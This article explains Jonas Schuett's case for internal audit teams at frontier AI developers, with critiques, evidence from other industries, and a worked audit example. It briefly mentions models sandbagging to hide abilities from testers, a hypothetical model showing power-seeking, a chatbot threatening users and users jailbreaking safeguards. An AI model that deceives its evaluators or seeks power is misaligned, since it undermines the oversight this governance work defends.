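# Jonas Schuett's case for an internal audit function at frontier AI developers

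## What is an internal audit function, and what did Schuett propose?

An internal audit function is a team inside a company that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports its findings to the board of directors. The team is independent of senior management, so executives cannot steer its work. Banks, airlines and large technology firms commonly have one. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, argues that the companies building the most capable AI models need one too. He first made the full case in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). He starts from the idea that these companies have to invent some safety methods themselves, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, but can borrow much of the rest from industries that have managed serious risks for longer.

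Schuett trained as a lawyer and works on risk management, corporate governance and regulation. His OECD expert group profile, *Jonas Schuett*, lists earlier posts as an AI adviser at the UK Cabinet Office and an intern at Google DeepMind, one of the companies his proposal addresses. His current GovAI staff page lists him as *Jonas Freund*. He leads the centre's risk management team and advises AI companies and governments.

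### Two meanings of the term

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) uses "internal audit" in the sense used by specialists in corporate governance, which is narrower than the sense common in writing on AI, where it means any audit that an organisation carries out on itself. An internal audit function in the narrower sense evaluates whether a company's processes for risk management, control and governance are adequate and effective. It does this to give the board assurance, meaning an evidence-based statement about whether those processes work. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, typically to the audit committee. Its head usually has the title of chief audit executive.

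In one example from the 2023 preprint, a developer's own staff look for ways outsiders could misuse an unreleased model and report the results to the head of research. This is an internal audit in the loose sense, because the auditors belong to the organisation, but not in the narrow sense, because they examine a model rather than the company's risk management and report to an executive rather than the board.

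Even in the loose sense, there is no agreed boundary between internal and external audits. Schuett calls an audit external if the auditor does not belong to the audited organisation. Abeba Birhane and colleagues instead use whether the auditor has a contract with the company. Schuett points out that their test would make METR an internal auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned it to evaluate their models, even though it is a separate research organisation.

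Companies also have bodies that resemble an internal audit function without being one. An institutional review board checks the methods of research on human subjects. An ethics board may advise on the release of a model or interpret the company's principles. A company could in theory design an ethics board that reviews its risk management independently of the executives, but Schuett knew of none in 2023. Internal auditors differ from these bodies because they "supervise the supervisors," as Schuett puts it, by assessing how well risk managers assess risks.

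### The Three Lines Model

Schuett places the function within the Three Lines Model, which divides risk work among teams to avoid duplication and gaps. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's association, publishes the best-known version. The model's origin is uncertain, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and connects its rise to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, after which supervisors began to recommend it to banks. It was called "Three Lines of Defense" until July 2020, when the IIA dropped "of Defense", explaining in *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020) that decisions about risk concern opportunities as much as defence. The IIA updated the model again on 8 July 2026. In the IIA's *Statements of Position*, internal audit remains the independent third line.

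The first line provides the company's products and services and is responsible for the risks that come with them. At an AI developer, the research and product teams make up the first line. They have to identify what could go wrong with a model, estimate how likely and severe it would be, and reduce the risk, for instance by training the model further on selected data or by letting customers use it only through a controlled interface. Responsibility rises in steps from the lead of a single research project to the executive in charge of research or product development.

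The second line supports the first with expertise, monitors it and challenges it. A central risk team belongs here, as does a legal and compliance team that advises but does not make the decisions. Schuett is wary of giving this role to the technical safety, ethics or policy teams that AI companies often have, because in practice they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

Internal audit is the third line, which examines the work of the other two and takes no direct part in core operations. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks. The research team runs the tests and proposes safeguards. The risk team asks why the tests left out certain kinds of attack and helps design better tests. The internal auditors then examine how the company decides which tests to run and whether the risk team's objections changed anything.

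The first two lines answer to management, while the third answers to the board. External auditors and supervisory authorities are outside all three lines and are even more independent. Schuett does not think critics' objections discredit the model as a whole.

### What the board can and cannot know

The board sets a company's priorities, is legally responsible for overseeing its risks and can replace its chief executive. But the board's non-executive members work part-time and depend on the executives for information. The executives have their own interests, so a head of research whose career could benefit from releasing a model might play down its dangers. Executives also tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Schuett describes this as a principal–agent problem, in which the principal (here the board) is responsible for work that the agents (here the executives) carry out and know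 much more about.

Schuett's remedy is a second reporting line to the board. The chief risk officer, the senior executive responsible for risk management, reports how high the risk is and what the company has done about it, and the chief audit executive reports how far the board can trust that account. In the example of the computer attacks, the chief risk officer might report a low risk because the model failed most of the tests. The chief audit executive might then report that the people who built the model also ran the tests, or that nobody tried the model with the tools a real attacker would have. The chief audit executive would not normally give a separate estimate of the risk.

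The function therefore reduces risk indirectly. It gives the board better information, but the risk falls only if the directors then press the executives to fix the problems the auditors found.

A board can also receive too many reports. Besides internal audit, it may hear from compliance staff, quality controllers and external auditors, who use different methods and vocabulary. If nobody coordinates them, the directors tire of the reports, and some risks may still go unexamined because each group assumed another had covered them. Combined Assurance is the practice of coordinating these groups so that the board gets one coherent picture. Internal audit does much of this work, and the IIA's professional standards require the chief audit executive to coordinate with the other providers and to consider relying on their work.

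When Schuett was writing in 2024, outsiders and in-house teams tested AI developers' models, and "red teams" deliberately tried to make them misbehave, but hardly anyone checked the companies' internal governance. He gives the example of a board that believes the company's safety framework (its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards) is effective, without knowing that the company never put parts of it into practice. Testing the model alone would not reveal this.

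Schuett sees external audit as a complement to the internal function. Internal auditors work year-round and can see material that a company might not show to outsiders. External auditors usually assess a company at a single point in time, but they are harder for management to influence. Schuett has since worked on external auditing too. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which GovAI lists among his publications, proposes that third parties verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information.

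### How common the function is elsewhere

For the preprint, Schuett checked proxy statements, which US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all seemed to have internal audit teams, as did the chip makers NVIDIA and Intel, the banks Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and American Airlines and Delta. These examples were hand-picked, but they support his more general statement that most public companies have such a team. EU law requires banks to have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a later paper on the same idea, also treats internal audit as standard at listed firms, in financial services and in public institutions.

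Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the Three Lines Model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the share was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions. Both surveys are weak evidence about companies in general, because they questioned people who work in internal audit and so were unlikely to include companies without an internal audit function.

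Not every publicly traded company has to have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires one of every company it lists and allows a company to outsource it, though not to the firm that audits its accounts. Nasdaq, where the big technology companies are listed, has no such rule. Dunshee (2026) reports in *IPOs* that the New York exchange has proposed giving newly listed companies five years to set up the function instead of one. The exchange argues that young companies struggle to build a capable team while adjusting to being public, and that they will build a better function if they have more time. Internal auditors objected, according to CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline*, and the comment period closed on 8 September 2026. The proposal is relevant to AI developers because they are also young and fast-growing, but Schuett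 wants them to set up the function before any rule requires it.

### From preprint to journal article

Schuett first raised the idea in a December 2022 preprint that applied all three lines to AI companies, by which he meant research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind and big technology firms such as Google and Microsoft. He asked how these companies could adopt the model and whether it would reduce risks from AI. In May 2023 he published a separate preprint on the third line, internal audit. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a revised version of this second preprint online on 21 October 2024, under a new title.

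| | Preprint, May 2023 | Article, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies addressed | "AGI labs": organisations with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence | "Frontier AI developers": any organisation whose general-purpose models match or exceed the most advanced ones |
| Benefits | Better risk management; a better-informed board; a signal of responsibility; a contact for whistleblowers | Finding ineffective risk management; a better-informed board; a contact for whistleblowers |
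| Limitations | Friction; little empirical evidence; dependence on individuals; cost; no silver bullet | Friction; capture by senior management; dependence on individuals |
| Practical guidance | A blueprint for setting up and running the team | Lessons from internal audits of information technology |

The change of name widened the proposal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In 2023 Schuett counted only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as pursuing it, though he said his advice "might also apply" to Microsoft and Meta. The later definition covers companies according to what their models can do, whatever their ambitions.

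The article also explains more fully than the preprint why AI companies in particular should want an internal audit function, with a much longer discussion of the dangers. Schuett sets out five governance challenges. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Companies struggle to prevent a released model from causing harm. Models spread quickly, through open release, copying and theft. The risks are hard to assess, partly because many have no precedent. Finally, the companies do not seem to follow established practice in risk governance.

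Schuett takes six conditions for a good audit from research on information technology audits. Auditors need a proper method, enough time, the support of senior management, prompt and honest answers from the people they examine, a clearly defined scope, and help in adapting when the organisation changes. He acknowledges that AI developers met these conditions poorly. No audit method for frontier AI existed, and any method could soon be out of date. Companies in a hurry to release models might rush their auditors, and executives might see little reason to support auditors that no law required.

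Two of the cuts matter for judging the argument. The article omits the blueprint, leaving open how a developer should set up such a team and what the team would do day to day. It also no longer lists the lack of evidence as a limitation. In the preprint, Schuett cited studies from other industries that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and less fraud, but conceded that these findings did not match the benefits he was claiming. The article cites largely the same studies in its literature review without that concession, though he still calls for empirical research once a developer has set up a team. The signal of responsibility is now a closing remark about good publicity for the first developer to set one up.

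In 2023, Schuett left open how to get companies to adopt an internal audit function. By 2024, he thought that society should not rely on their goodwill and would eventually need rules for frontier AI, possibly including a requirement to have one.

In the May 2023 version of his paper, Schuett wrote that, judging by public information, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have internal audit teams. In the October 2024 version, he still saw no such function at frontier AI developers, which also seemed to lack a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. He acknowledged that companies might have such structures without disclosing them, or might use other names for them. Schuett's own list includes the internal audit team of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but he argues that audit teams at big technology firms often neglect the risks that AI poses to society. He proposes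 that such firms assign some of their existing auditors to those risks, while independent labs would have to create a new team.

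## How would internal audit reduce risk, and does the argument hold?

Internal auditors can help with some of the five governance challenges in Schuett's article much more easily than others. Unexpected capabilities are hard to catch because nobody can test for all of them, so people sometimes discover one long after a model's release. Deployment safety is difficult because users can bypass a model's safeguards through prompting ("jailbreaking") or remove them by training it further. Internal auditors can check whether the company looks for dangerous abilities in a sensible way and tests its safeguards before relying on them, but they cannot solve either problem.

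Auditors can partly address proliferation, the rapid spread of models. They can examine the company's defences against theft and how it decides whether to release a model openly, but they have no influence over outsiders who reproduce a popular model within a year or two.

Auditors can act directly on the last two challenges. AI risk assessment methods are cruder than those in aviation or nuclear power, and auditors routinely judge whether a method fits its purpose. An internal audit function is also itself one of the risk governance structures that developers lack. It would not replace a chief risk officer or a central risk team, and without them the auditors would have less to audit.

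### Finding practices that do not work

Schuett's main example is model evaluations, the tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities. A company may never test for a particular dangerous capability. The auditors would look at how it chooses its tests and ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what tests other developers run. Laboratory results also may not reliably show how a model behaves in the real world. Schuett suggests that the auditors try to predict later results from early ones, which would help executives judge how much to trust the tests.

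The people who build a model often test it too, and they have reasons to want it released. The auditors would sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. Schuett notes that this conflict of interest mainly affects checks during training. Before a release, a separate team may run tests with prompts that the builders have not seen. Most tests also record what a model does without explaining why, so a model capable of deception could hide an ability from its testers (researchers call this "sandbagging"). Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves. Schuett compares this to the work of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which tries to show how the company's safety methods could fail.

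Of these tasks, examining how a company chooses its tests is normal audit work, but predicting results and probing models for deception are closer to research. An audit team that does this research will later have to judge work it took part in. A developer could avoid this by giving the experiments to a separate team and having the auditors check whether executives act on the results.

Internal audit fits security more easily. Schuett cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which suggested that the leading developers could not defend themselves against advanced attackers. The auditors could hire an outside red team to look for weaknesses. They could also check whether the company follows published standards for secure software, such as those of the US standards agency NIST.

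The auditors could also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote the article, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause development and deployment if the company's safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who assess the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. They might also follow the framework's procedures without achieving its purpose. Auditors who only read documents could miss both problems, which is a good reason for Schuett's suggestion that they also attend meetings and interview staff.

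### Informing the board

Schuett uses the events at OpenAI in November 2023 to illustrate what can happen when a board is poorly informed. The directors reportedly felt that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had withheld important information and even lied to them. They dismissed him, and some of them then had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett warns that many details were not public and says it is difficult to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed. He concludes only that a gap in knowledge between a board and its executives can have very large consequences.

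Schuett's caution is justified. An internal audit team reports on how a company manages risk, so it would have helped the directors only if the disputed matters involved risk management. The directors who resigned had also tried and failed to use their power over the chief executive, so better information might not have been enough.

The powers developers have given their boards are a better argument for informing them. Shortly after the dispute, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which gave the new board a role in certain decisions and let it overrule senior management. Anthropic's framework required the board to approve any update to it. Directors with these powers need a source of information other than the executives they may have to overrule.

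### A contact for whistleblowers

Schuett would also let employees take concerns about misconduct to the audit team. He imagines an engineer who is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead or any other executive. Because the auditors belong to the company, the engineer could describe the model to them without leaking anything, which matters if the information would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The auditors could then take the case to the board or advise the engineer on what else to do.

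Schuett admits that this is not a typical role for internal audit, although researchers have discussed it. It would work only if employees believed that the auditors were independent.

### Evidence from other industries

When Schuett made his case in 2023, no one had studied how well internal audit works at AI companies, so he relied on studies from other industries. One of these, *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020), compared internally audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company. The heads of the audited units reported greater reductions in risk and greater improvements in performance.

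Comparing units within one company is a good design because anything that affects the whole company affects both groups. The risk ratings are a weakness, since they are the opinions of the units' own managers, who may want to show that they dealt with the auditors' findings. The companies also all had internal auditors already, so the comparison shows what an audit may do for a unit but not what a new audit function does for a company.

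Carcello and colleagues also found greater reductions in risk at companies whose internal audit function had been through a quality review and at companies that used the function to train future managers. The finding about training fits poorly with Schuett's emphasis on independence, since an auditor who hopes to become a manager has a reason not to displease managers.

In *The Association between Internal Audit Operations-Related Services and Firm Operating Performance*, Jiang, Messier and Wood matched a 2010 survey of chief audit executives with the accounts of 268 listed companies outside the financial industry. They used the survey answers to score how involved each audit team was in the company's operations and strategy, as opposed to its financial reporting. Companies with above-median scores were more profitable. Their return on net operating assets (profit relative to the capital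 a business uses) was about 4.5 percentage points higher than that of the other companies, a large difference given that the median company's return was 4.6%.

Profitable companies might ask more of their auditors. Jiang and colleagues found some evidence against this, since a company's earlier profitability did not predict its score. When they matched 43 pairs of similar companies, the high-scoring companies again had higher returns on average, although the simple difference was only borderline significant. They still describe their result as an association, not proof of cause, because the survey took place only once, during an economic downturn.

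Jiang and colleagues found a significant link with profitability only among companies that compete through efficiency and low costs, not among those that grow by developing new products and markets. They had expected this, because internal auditors do not usually have the skills for product development. AI developers clearly belong to the second group, which makes the study harder to apply to them. But profit is a poor measure of the risk reduction Schuett hopes for, so the result does not show that internal audit would fail to make AI developers safer.

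Schuett cites a third study, by Lin and colleagues (2011), on material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's controls over its financial reporting. Jiang and colleagues cite it as evidence that high-quality internal audit goes together with better controls. However, companies' disclosures of these weaknesses are hard to interpret, because good auditors both prevent weaknesses and uncover existing ones.

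The value of internal audit was already in dispute outside AI. Jiang and colleagues recount that the Nasdaq stock exchange once proposed to require it and received 16 comment letters, 13 of them opposed. One of the main complaints was too little evidence that the benefits justified the cost.

In 2023, Schuett conceded that such findings did not match the benefits he was claiming, and that even matching findings might not carry over because AI developers are structurally different from other companies and the risks from AI are broader. He called the benefits "somewhat speculative". The most important gap is that none of these three studies measured whether the board was better informed, which his argument depends on.

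### Capture by management

An audit team may formally report to the board but still serve the executives in practice. Roussy (2013), in *Internal auditors’ roles*, interviewed 42 experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration and concluded that they had become helpers and protectors of the top manager. They helped by giving guidance and supporting the organisation's performance, and they protected the manager by shielding them and keeping secrets. Auditors at a technology company may not resemble Quebec's public servants, but an engineer with a complaint about a model would have good reason to avoid an auditor who keeps the top manager's secrets.

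Auditors may also find it easier to criticise a procedure than their own leaders. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) describes an experiment in which internal auditors assessed flaws in a company's controls. They were less likely to call a flaw a material weakness when it concerned the "tone at the top" (the example senior leaders set) than when it concerned a specific process. A board that suspects its executives of rushing a release needs auditors to report problems with that tone.

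Formal independence may not solve the problem. Guénin-Paracini et al. point out that audit teams need the cooperation of the people they examine, and that cultivating good relations to get it can make the teams less willing to act on what they find. Guénin-Paracini et al. conclude that official arrangements to guarantee independence are unlikely to work, and that auditors have to renegotiate their independence constantly.

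The board also has to decide how far to trust the auditors. In *Internal Audit*, Roussy and Rodrigue (2018) studied the techniques chief audit executives use to manage how they come across when they account for their work to the audit committee each year. Directors who appoint an auditor to check the executives' reports therefore still depend on someone who has a reason to try to look good.

Schuett accepts much of this. He writes that senior managers often find informal ways to exercise influence and that every internal audit function struggles to stay independent.

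### False comfort

Critics of the Three Lines Model draw on the experience of banks. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. In its view, banks had blurred responsibility for risk, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who ran the business. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto made similar criticisms in *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (2015). They proposed a fourth line of external auditors and supervisors, working closely with internal auditors. Tim Leech and Lauren Hanlon (2016) argued for five lines, with explicit roles for the chief executive and the board.

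The commission concluded that banks had relied too much on the model that includes internal audit, which casts doubt on one of Schuett's assumptions. In 2023 he acknowledged that internal audit could create a false sense of security, but he did not expect this to be a major issue because he doubted that people at AI companies would rely on it too much. None of this is an argument for doing without internal auditors, and Arndorfer and Minto's remedy relies on them.

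An internal audit function could mislead the public as well. In a footnote, Schuett cites the accounting scholar Michael Power's concern that an organisation may gain legitimacy simply from being audited, whether or not the audit has any substance. Power was writing about external audits, but Schuett says the concern might also apply to internal ones. It may even be more serious for internal audits, because internal auditors need permission to show their reports to outsiders, so the public might know only that a team exists. Schuett expects the first company to set up such a team to get good publicity, and it could do so even if the team changed nothing.

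### What outsiders can add

To guard against capture, Schuett argues that developers also need outside checks, mainly from external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards. He wants everyone who gives the board assurance to use the same terms, threat models and risk thresholds, and to submit joint reports where appropriate. He also wants outside testers to share their methods and results with one another. This coordination would make the reports easier for directors to use, but groups that share a threat model are likely to overlook the same threats.

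In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues, including Schuett, propose that an independent outside party assess whether a company is following its own safety framework. Schuett had earlier suggested this task for internal auditors, but an outside reviewer could also reassure people beyond the company. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews cost money, create security risks and could damage a company's reputation.

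A compliance review measures a company against its own promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Besides released products, they would examine the models a company uses internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, each providing more confidence in the findings than the one below. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The plan requires many more audit providers in a short time, without a loss of quality, and technical work to make the higher levels possible.

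External auditors can vouch for a company to regulators and customers, they can compare several developers, and their careers do not depend on the executives they examine. But companies can influence them too. In *When the client is a former auditor*, Daoust and Malsch studied 36 former auditors who now dealt with auditors on behalf of the companies under audit. These former auditors used their expertise and connections to influence the audits, for example by filtering the information that the auditors received. AI developers could gain similar influence by hiring people from the organisations that audit them.

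Internal auditors know a company's norms and culture better than external auditors can, and employees can approach them at any time. If external auditors gain the deep access that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, internal auditors will lose much of their advantage in seeing confidential material, but their year-round presence would still be useful. An external auditor who finds in March that a developer skipped a safety test may not know whether it skips the test again in June, but an internal auditor can check.

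## How would such a team be set up, and what would it do?

Schuett's only detailed plan for an internal audit team is the blueprint in his 2023 preprint. He based it on the IIA's 2017 professional standards, which the IIA has since replaced with new ones that took effect on 9 January 2025, according to its *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The blueprint is still usable because the new standards keep much of the old content, as the IIA's *Two-Way Mapping* shows. The new standards also describe in detail what the board has to do, which the blueprint mostly doesn't specify.

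### The charter

A developer would start by writing an internal audit charter, which sets out the team's responsibilities, scope, access and reporting lines. In Schuett's draft wording, the team both advises the board on risk and gives it assurance. He would let the team examine every risk management practice in the company, though it could begin with the most severe risks, including risks to humanity's survival.

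An AI developer would need to word its rules on access carefully, because the auditors may have to see unreleased models and listen to senior researchers discuss sensitive decisions. If someone refused them access, the auditors would tell the board, which could press the executives to grant it.

Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board approves the charter, the audit plan and the budget, and authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive. The board and the chief audit executive should meet at least once a year without management present. But the chief audit executive usually also reports to a senior executive, ideally the chief executive, on administrative matters. The board only gives input on the chief audit executive's performance review and pay, which leaves executives some influence over the person who checks their work. A developer worried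 about this influence could have the board decide both the review and the pay.

### Hiring the team

Schuett would prefer a chief audit executive with practical audit experience, perhaps gained in the same job at another technology company. This person must be willing to have difficult conversations with executives and directors. Deep knowledge of AI is less important for this role than for the rest of the team. Schuett doubts that any candidate has all the qualities he lists, and he offers no solution.

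Schuett suggests that most developers start with two full-time auditors besides the chief audit executive and grow to three to five over the next two years. A fast-growing company, or one whose next models are especially risky, might need more. The auditors should understand auditing and how companies build and release advanced models, and they should have no other role in the company.

Few people know both AI and auditing. A developer could hire auditors from other industries and teach them about AI, but people used to worrying about lawsuits and bad publicity might not grasp how much more is at stake. It could instead teach auditing to AI governance specialists, who might be easier to find but might learn too slowly or misjudge what is politically possible inside a company. Schuett recommends a mix of both. A developer might also recruit auditors from its own safety team, but they could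 then have to judge safeguards they had helped design. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants companies to keep auditors off any activity for which they were recently responsible, which could leave a team of two with only one person able to do a particular audit.

Schuett does not estimate the cost because it depends too much on the company. Most of the money would probably go to salaries and to setting up the function, including consultants and training. He expects the benefits to outweigh the cost in most cases, partly because a company could get some of the benefits cheaply by asking one or two employees to assess its risk management part-time. Part-time auditors would break his rule that auditors have no other role. They might find flaws, but they could not give the board an independent account because they would still work for the executives.

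The board also needs to know whether the auditors are competent. Schuett suggests reviewing their work internally about once a year and externally every two to three years. The IIA requires an external review only every five years, which is a long time in such a fast-changing industry. The IIA does not count it as independent when two companies review each other's audit teams, though three or more may be able to review one another in rotation. Rival AI developers would probably be reluctant to share their files for this.

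### An audit from start to finish

Auditors work in projects called engagements. Schuett describes four stages, which overlap in practice.

The chief audit executive plans each engagement by setting its question, scope and resources. The question can be narrow, such as how often a test gives a false alarm, or broad, with the team looking for as many flaws as possible. The scope might be one policy, one model or one kind of risk. Schuett suggests that two or more people work on each engagement for two to four weeks, with a budget for outside help such as a red team.

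**Gathering information.** The auditors find out how staff are supposed to manage the risk and how they actually do it. They read company policies and research on good practice, attend meetings, and interview junior and senior engineers.

**Assessment.** The auditors look for failures at each step of risk management. Staff may have missed a risk, misjudged its likelihood or severity, wrongly accepted it, or failed to reduce it enough. The auditors also look for the cause, which could be a poor method, a lack of time or authority, or pressure to release the model quickly. To test a practice, they can repeat a calculation, work through scenarios, or think about how someone could get around a safeguard. They can also ask an engineer to break a rule and see whether anyone notices.

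The chief audit executive reports to the board and informs senior management, ideally the chief risk officer. The report gives the question and scope, the main findings, and recommendations or an overall opinion. It should also mention practices that work well and any that the company could drop. The report can be an email if it is accurate and clear. If executives accept a risk that the chief audit executive considers unacceptable, the chief audit executive discusses it with them and takes it to the board if they cannot agree.

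### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has released a model to a few customers and plans to open it to the public in two months. The developer's safety framework requires staff to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to repeat the tests if the model changes substantially. A safety committee must also approve the release. The chief risk officer has told the board that the risk is low. The board asks the chief audit executive whether the risk assessment before the first release followed the framework, and two auditors get three weeks to find out.

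In the first week, the auditors turn the framework into a list of checks and collect evidence for each one, including the raw test results, the committee's minutes and the record of changes to the model. They interview the testers, the engineers who built the model and two members of the committee.

In the second week, the auditors compare the digital fingerprint of the model the testers examined with that of the model customers are using, and find that they do not match. After the tests, the engineers had trained the model for another nine days to make it better at answering scientific questions, and nobody had repeated the tests. The engineers had considered the change too small to be "substantial", a word the framework does not define. The committee had approved the release without knowing about the extra training.

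In the third week, the auditors watch the testers repeat a sample of the tests on the current model. The scores are slightly higher than before but still below the framework's limit. The auditors show their draft findings to the head of research, who accepts the facts but denies that the company violated the framework.

The chief audit executive then tells the board that the company ran the required tests, but on an earlier version of the model. The chief risk officer's conclusion may be right, but the evidence does not yet support it. In their report, the auditors recommend repeating all the tests before the public release and automatically blocking any version that does not match the tested one. They also ask the risk team to define what counts as a substantial change, and they include the head of research's objection. The board tells the executives to finish the tests before the release,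 and the auditors later check that the block works.

An auditor who read only the test report and the minutes would have found nothing wrong. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Francesca Gomez and colleagues, suggests comparing model versions, among other checks. It also recommends giving each finding a risk rating and a named person responsible for fixing it.

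### Delay and capacity

Repeating the tests could delay the public release, and developers are likely to object. Schuett gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released after six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision. He thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods. If the flaws were serious, the board might have ordered an investigation and a new assessment, adding weeks or months. Schuett also accepts that executives and researchers may find audits distracting and bureaucratic, or resist them for fear that the auditors will find flaws in their work.

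He replies that such a delay can be good for the company as well as for society. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, or 9%, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Microsoft received bad publicity when its Bing chatbot threatened users. These cases show that a rushed release can hurt a company, but not that internal audit prevents one. Both companies already seemed to have internal audit teams, by Schuett's account.

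Schuett wants the auditors to work all year, whatever the release schedule, so many audits would not delay anything. A small team's capacity may be a tighter limit. If two auditors work together on one engagement at a time, and each engagement takes two to four weeks, they can complete at most 12 to 24 in 48 working weeks. Planning the year, checking on old findings and handling urgent requests would reduce that number. Schuett expects several engagements to run in parallel, but his starting team is too small for that if each one needs two people.

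Schuett's engagements would take two people a total of 20 to 40 days. The audits in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan are much larger, at 80 to 100 days each. If a day means one person's working day, two auditors have 480 days between them in 48 weeks, enough for only five or six such audits.

### What to audit

Because the team would do so few audits a year, what it audits matters a great deal. Gomez and colleagues, writing for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, examine this choice and three others that the blueprint treats only briefly. They aim to inform how companies carry out one commitment in the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose AI.

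The audit team starts from a severe risk, such as criminals using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and traces the steps that could lead to it. Each point where the company could stop the attack is a possible subject for an audit. The chief audit executive ranks these subjects by how much risk remains despite existing safeguards, and the board approves the resulting audit plan.

A model-level audit examines whether capability tests and safety filters work. It deals directly with the source of the danger, but it needs scarce experts and can delay releases, and its findings go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work, and the findings stay valid for longer, but those findings don't show how dangerous the model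 is.

A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and what information they have. It is the cheapest kind of audit and the slowest to go out of date, but it can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known security holes unfixed before its 2017 data breach.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining audits at all three levels, because one level can catch what another misses, but this costs the most. They argue that system-level and governance-level audits give broader and more lasting coverage, because safety depends increasingly on how the company works as well as on the model. Yet model-level audits take up 200 of the 280 days in their sample plan. The plan is only an illustration, but it suggests that technical work could easily take up most of a small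 team's year.

### Who should do the work

An in-house team can follow a problem until someone fixes it and keeps sensitive material within the company's own security, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Outsourcing the whole function is quicker and brings in experienced auditors who can compare the company with others. But the company has to share more secrets, and an audit firm that also sells it consulting has a conflict of interest. A company can change its approach as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

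Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which an internal chief audit executive controls the audit plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. This also eases the skills shortage, since a team of two cannot include an expert on every danger. Co-sourcing takes more coordination, though, and the company has to settle who is responsible for each finding.

Co-sourcing allows the company to let only its own auditors see its most sensitive material. As a precedent, Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. This protects secrets, but it makes the review's conclusions depend on the accuracy of the company's answers.

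### How often to audit

Auditors in other industries typically review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues point out that an AI developer's risks can change much faster. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer could have been out of date by the end of the year.

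Revising the audit plan takes little effort, mostly from the chief audit executive, so Gomez and colleagues recommend at least an annual plan with regular updates, for example every quarter. Repeating the audits takes more work, much of it from safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for governance and stable systems, with more frequent ones for areas that change quickly or have just had a serious incident.

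They suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. That is longer than Schuett allows for an ordinary engagement, which is another reason to think his estimate is optimistic. Software could also check some safeguards continuously, for example by confirming that the company is keeping complete logs, but it would be expensive to build and somebody would have to check it.

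### What the auditors may see

Internal auditors normally have access to everything they need. At an AI developer, this access creates a security risk, because anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could use the model without the company's controls. Gomez and colleagues weigh this risk against what auditors lose when a company withholds each type of information.

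| Type of information | Examples | Security risk | What auditors cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, safety policies, board minutes | Low | Plan audits properly or assess governance |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Moderate | Judge whether safeguards are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Find out whether safeguards work in practice |
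| Technical | Model weights, logs, detailed test results | Highest | Check the model itself, or test its systems thoroughly |

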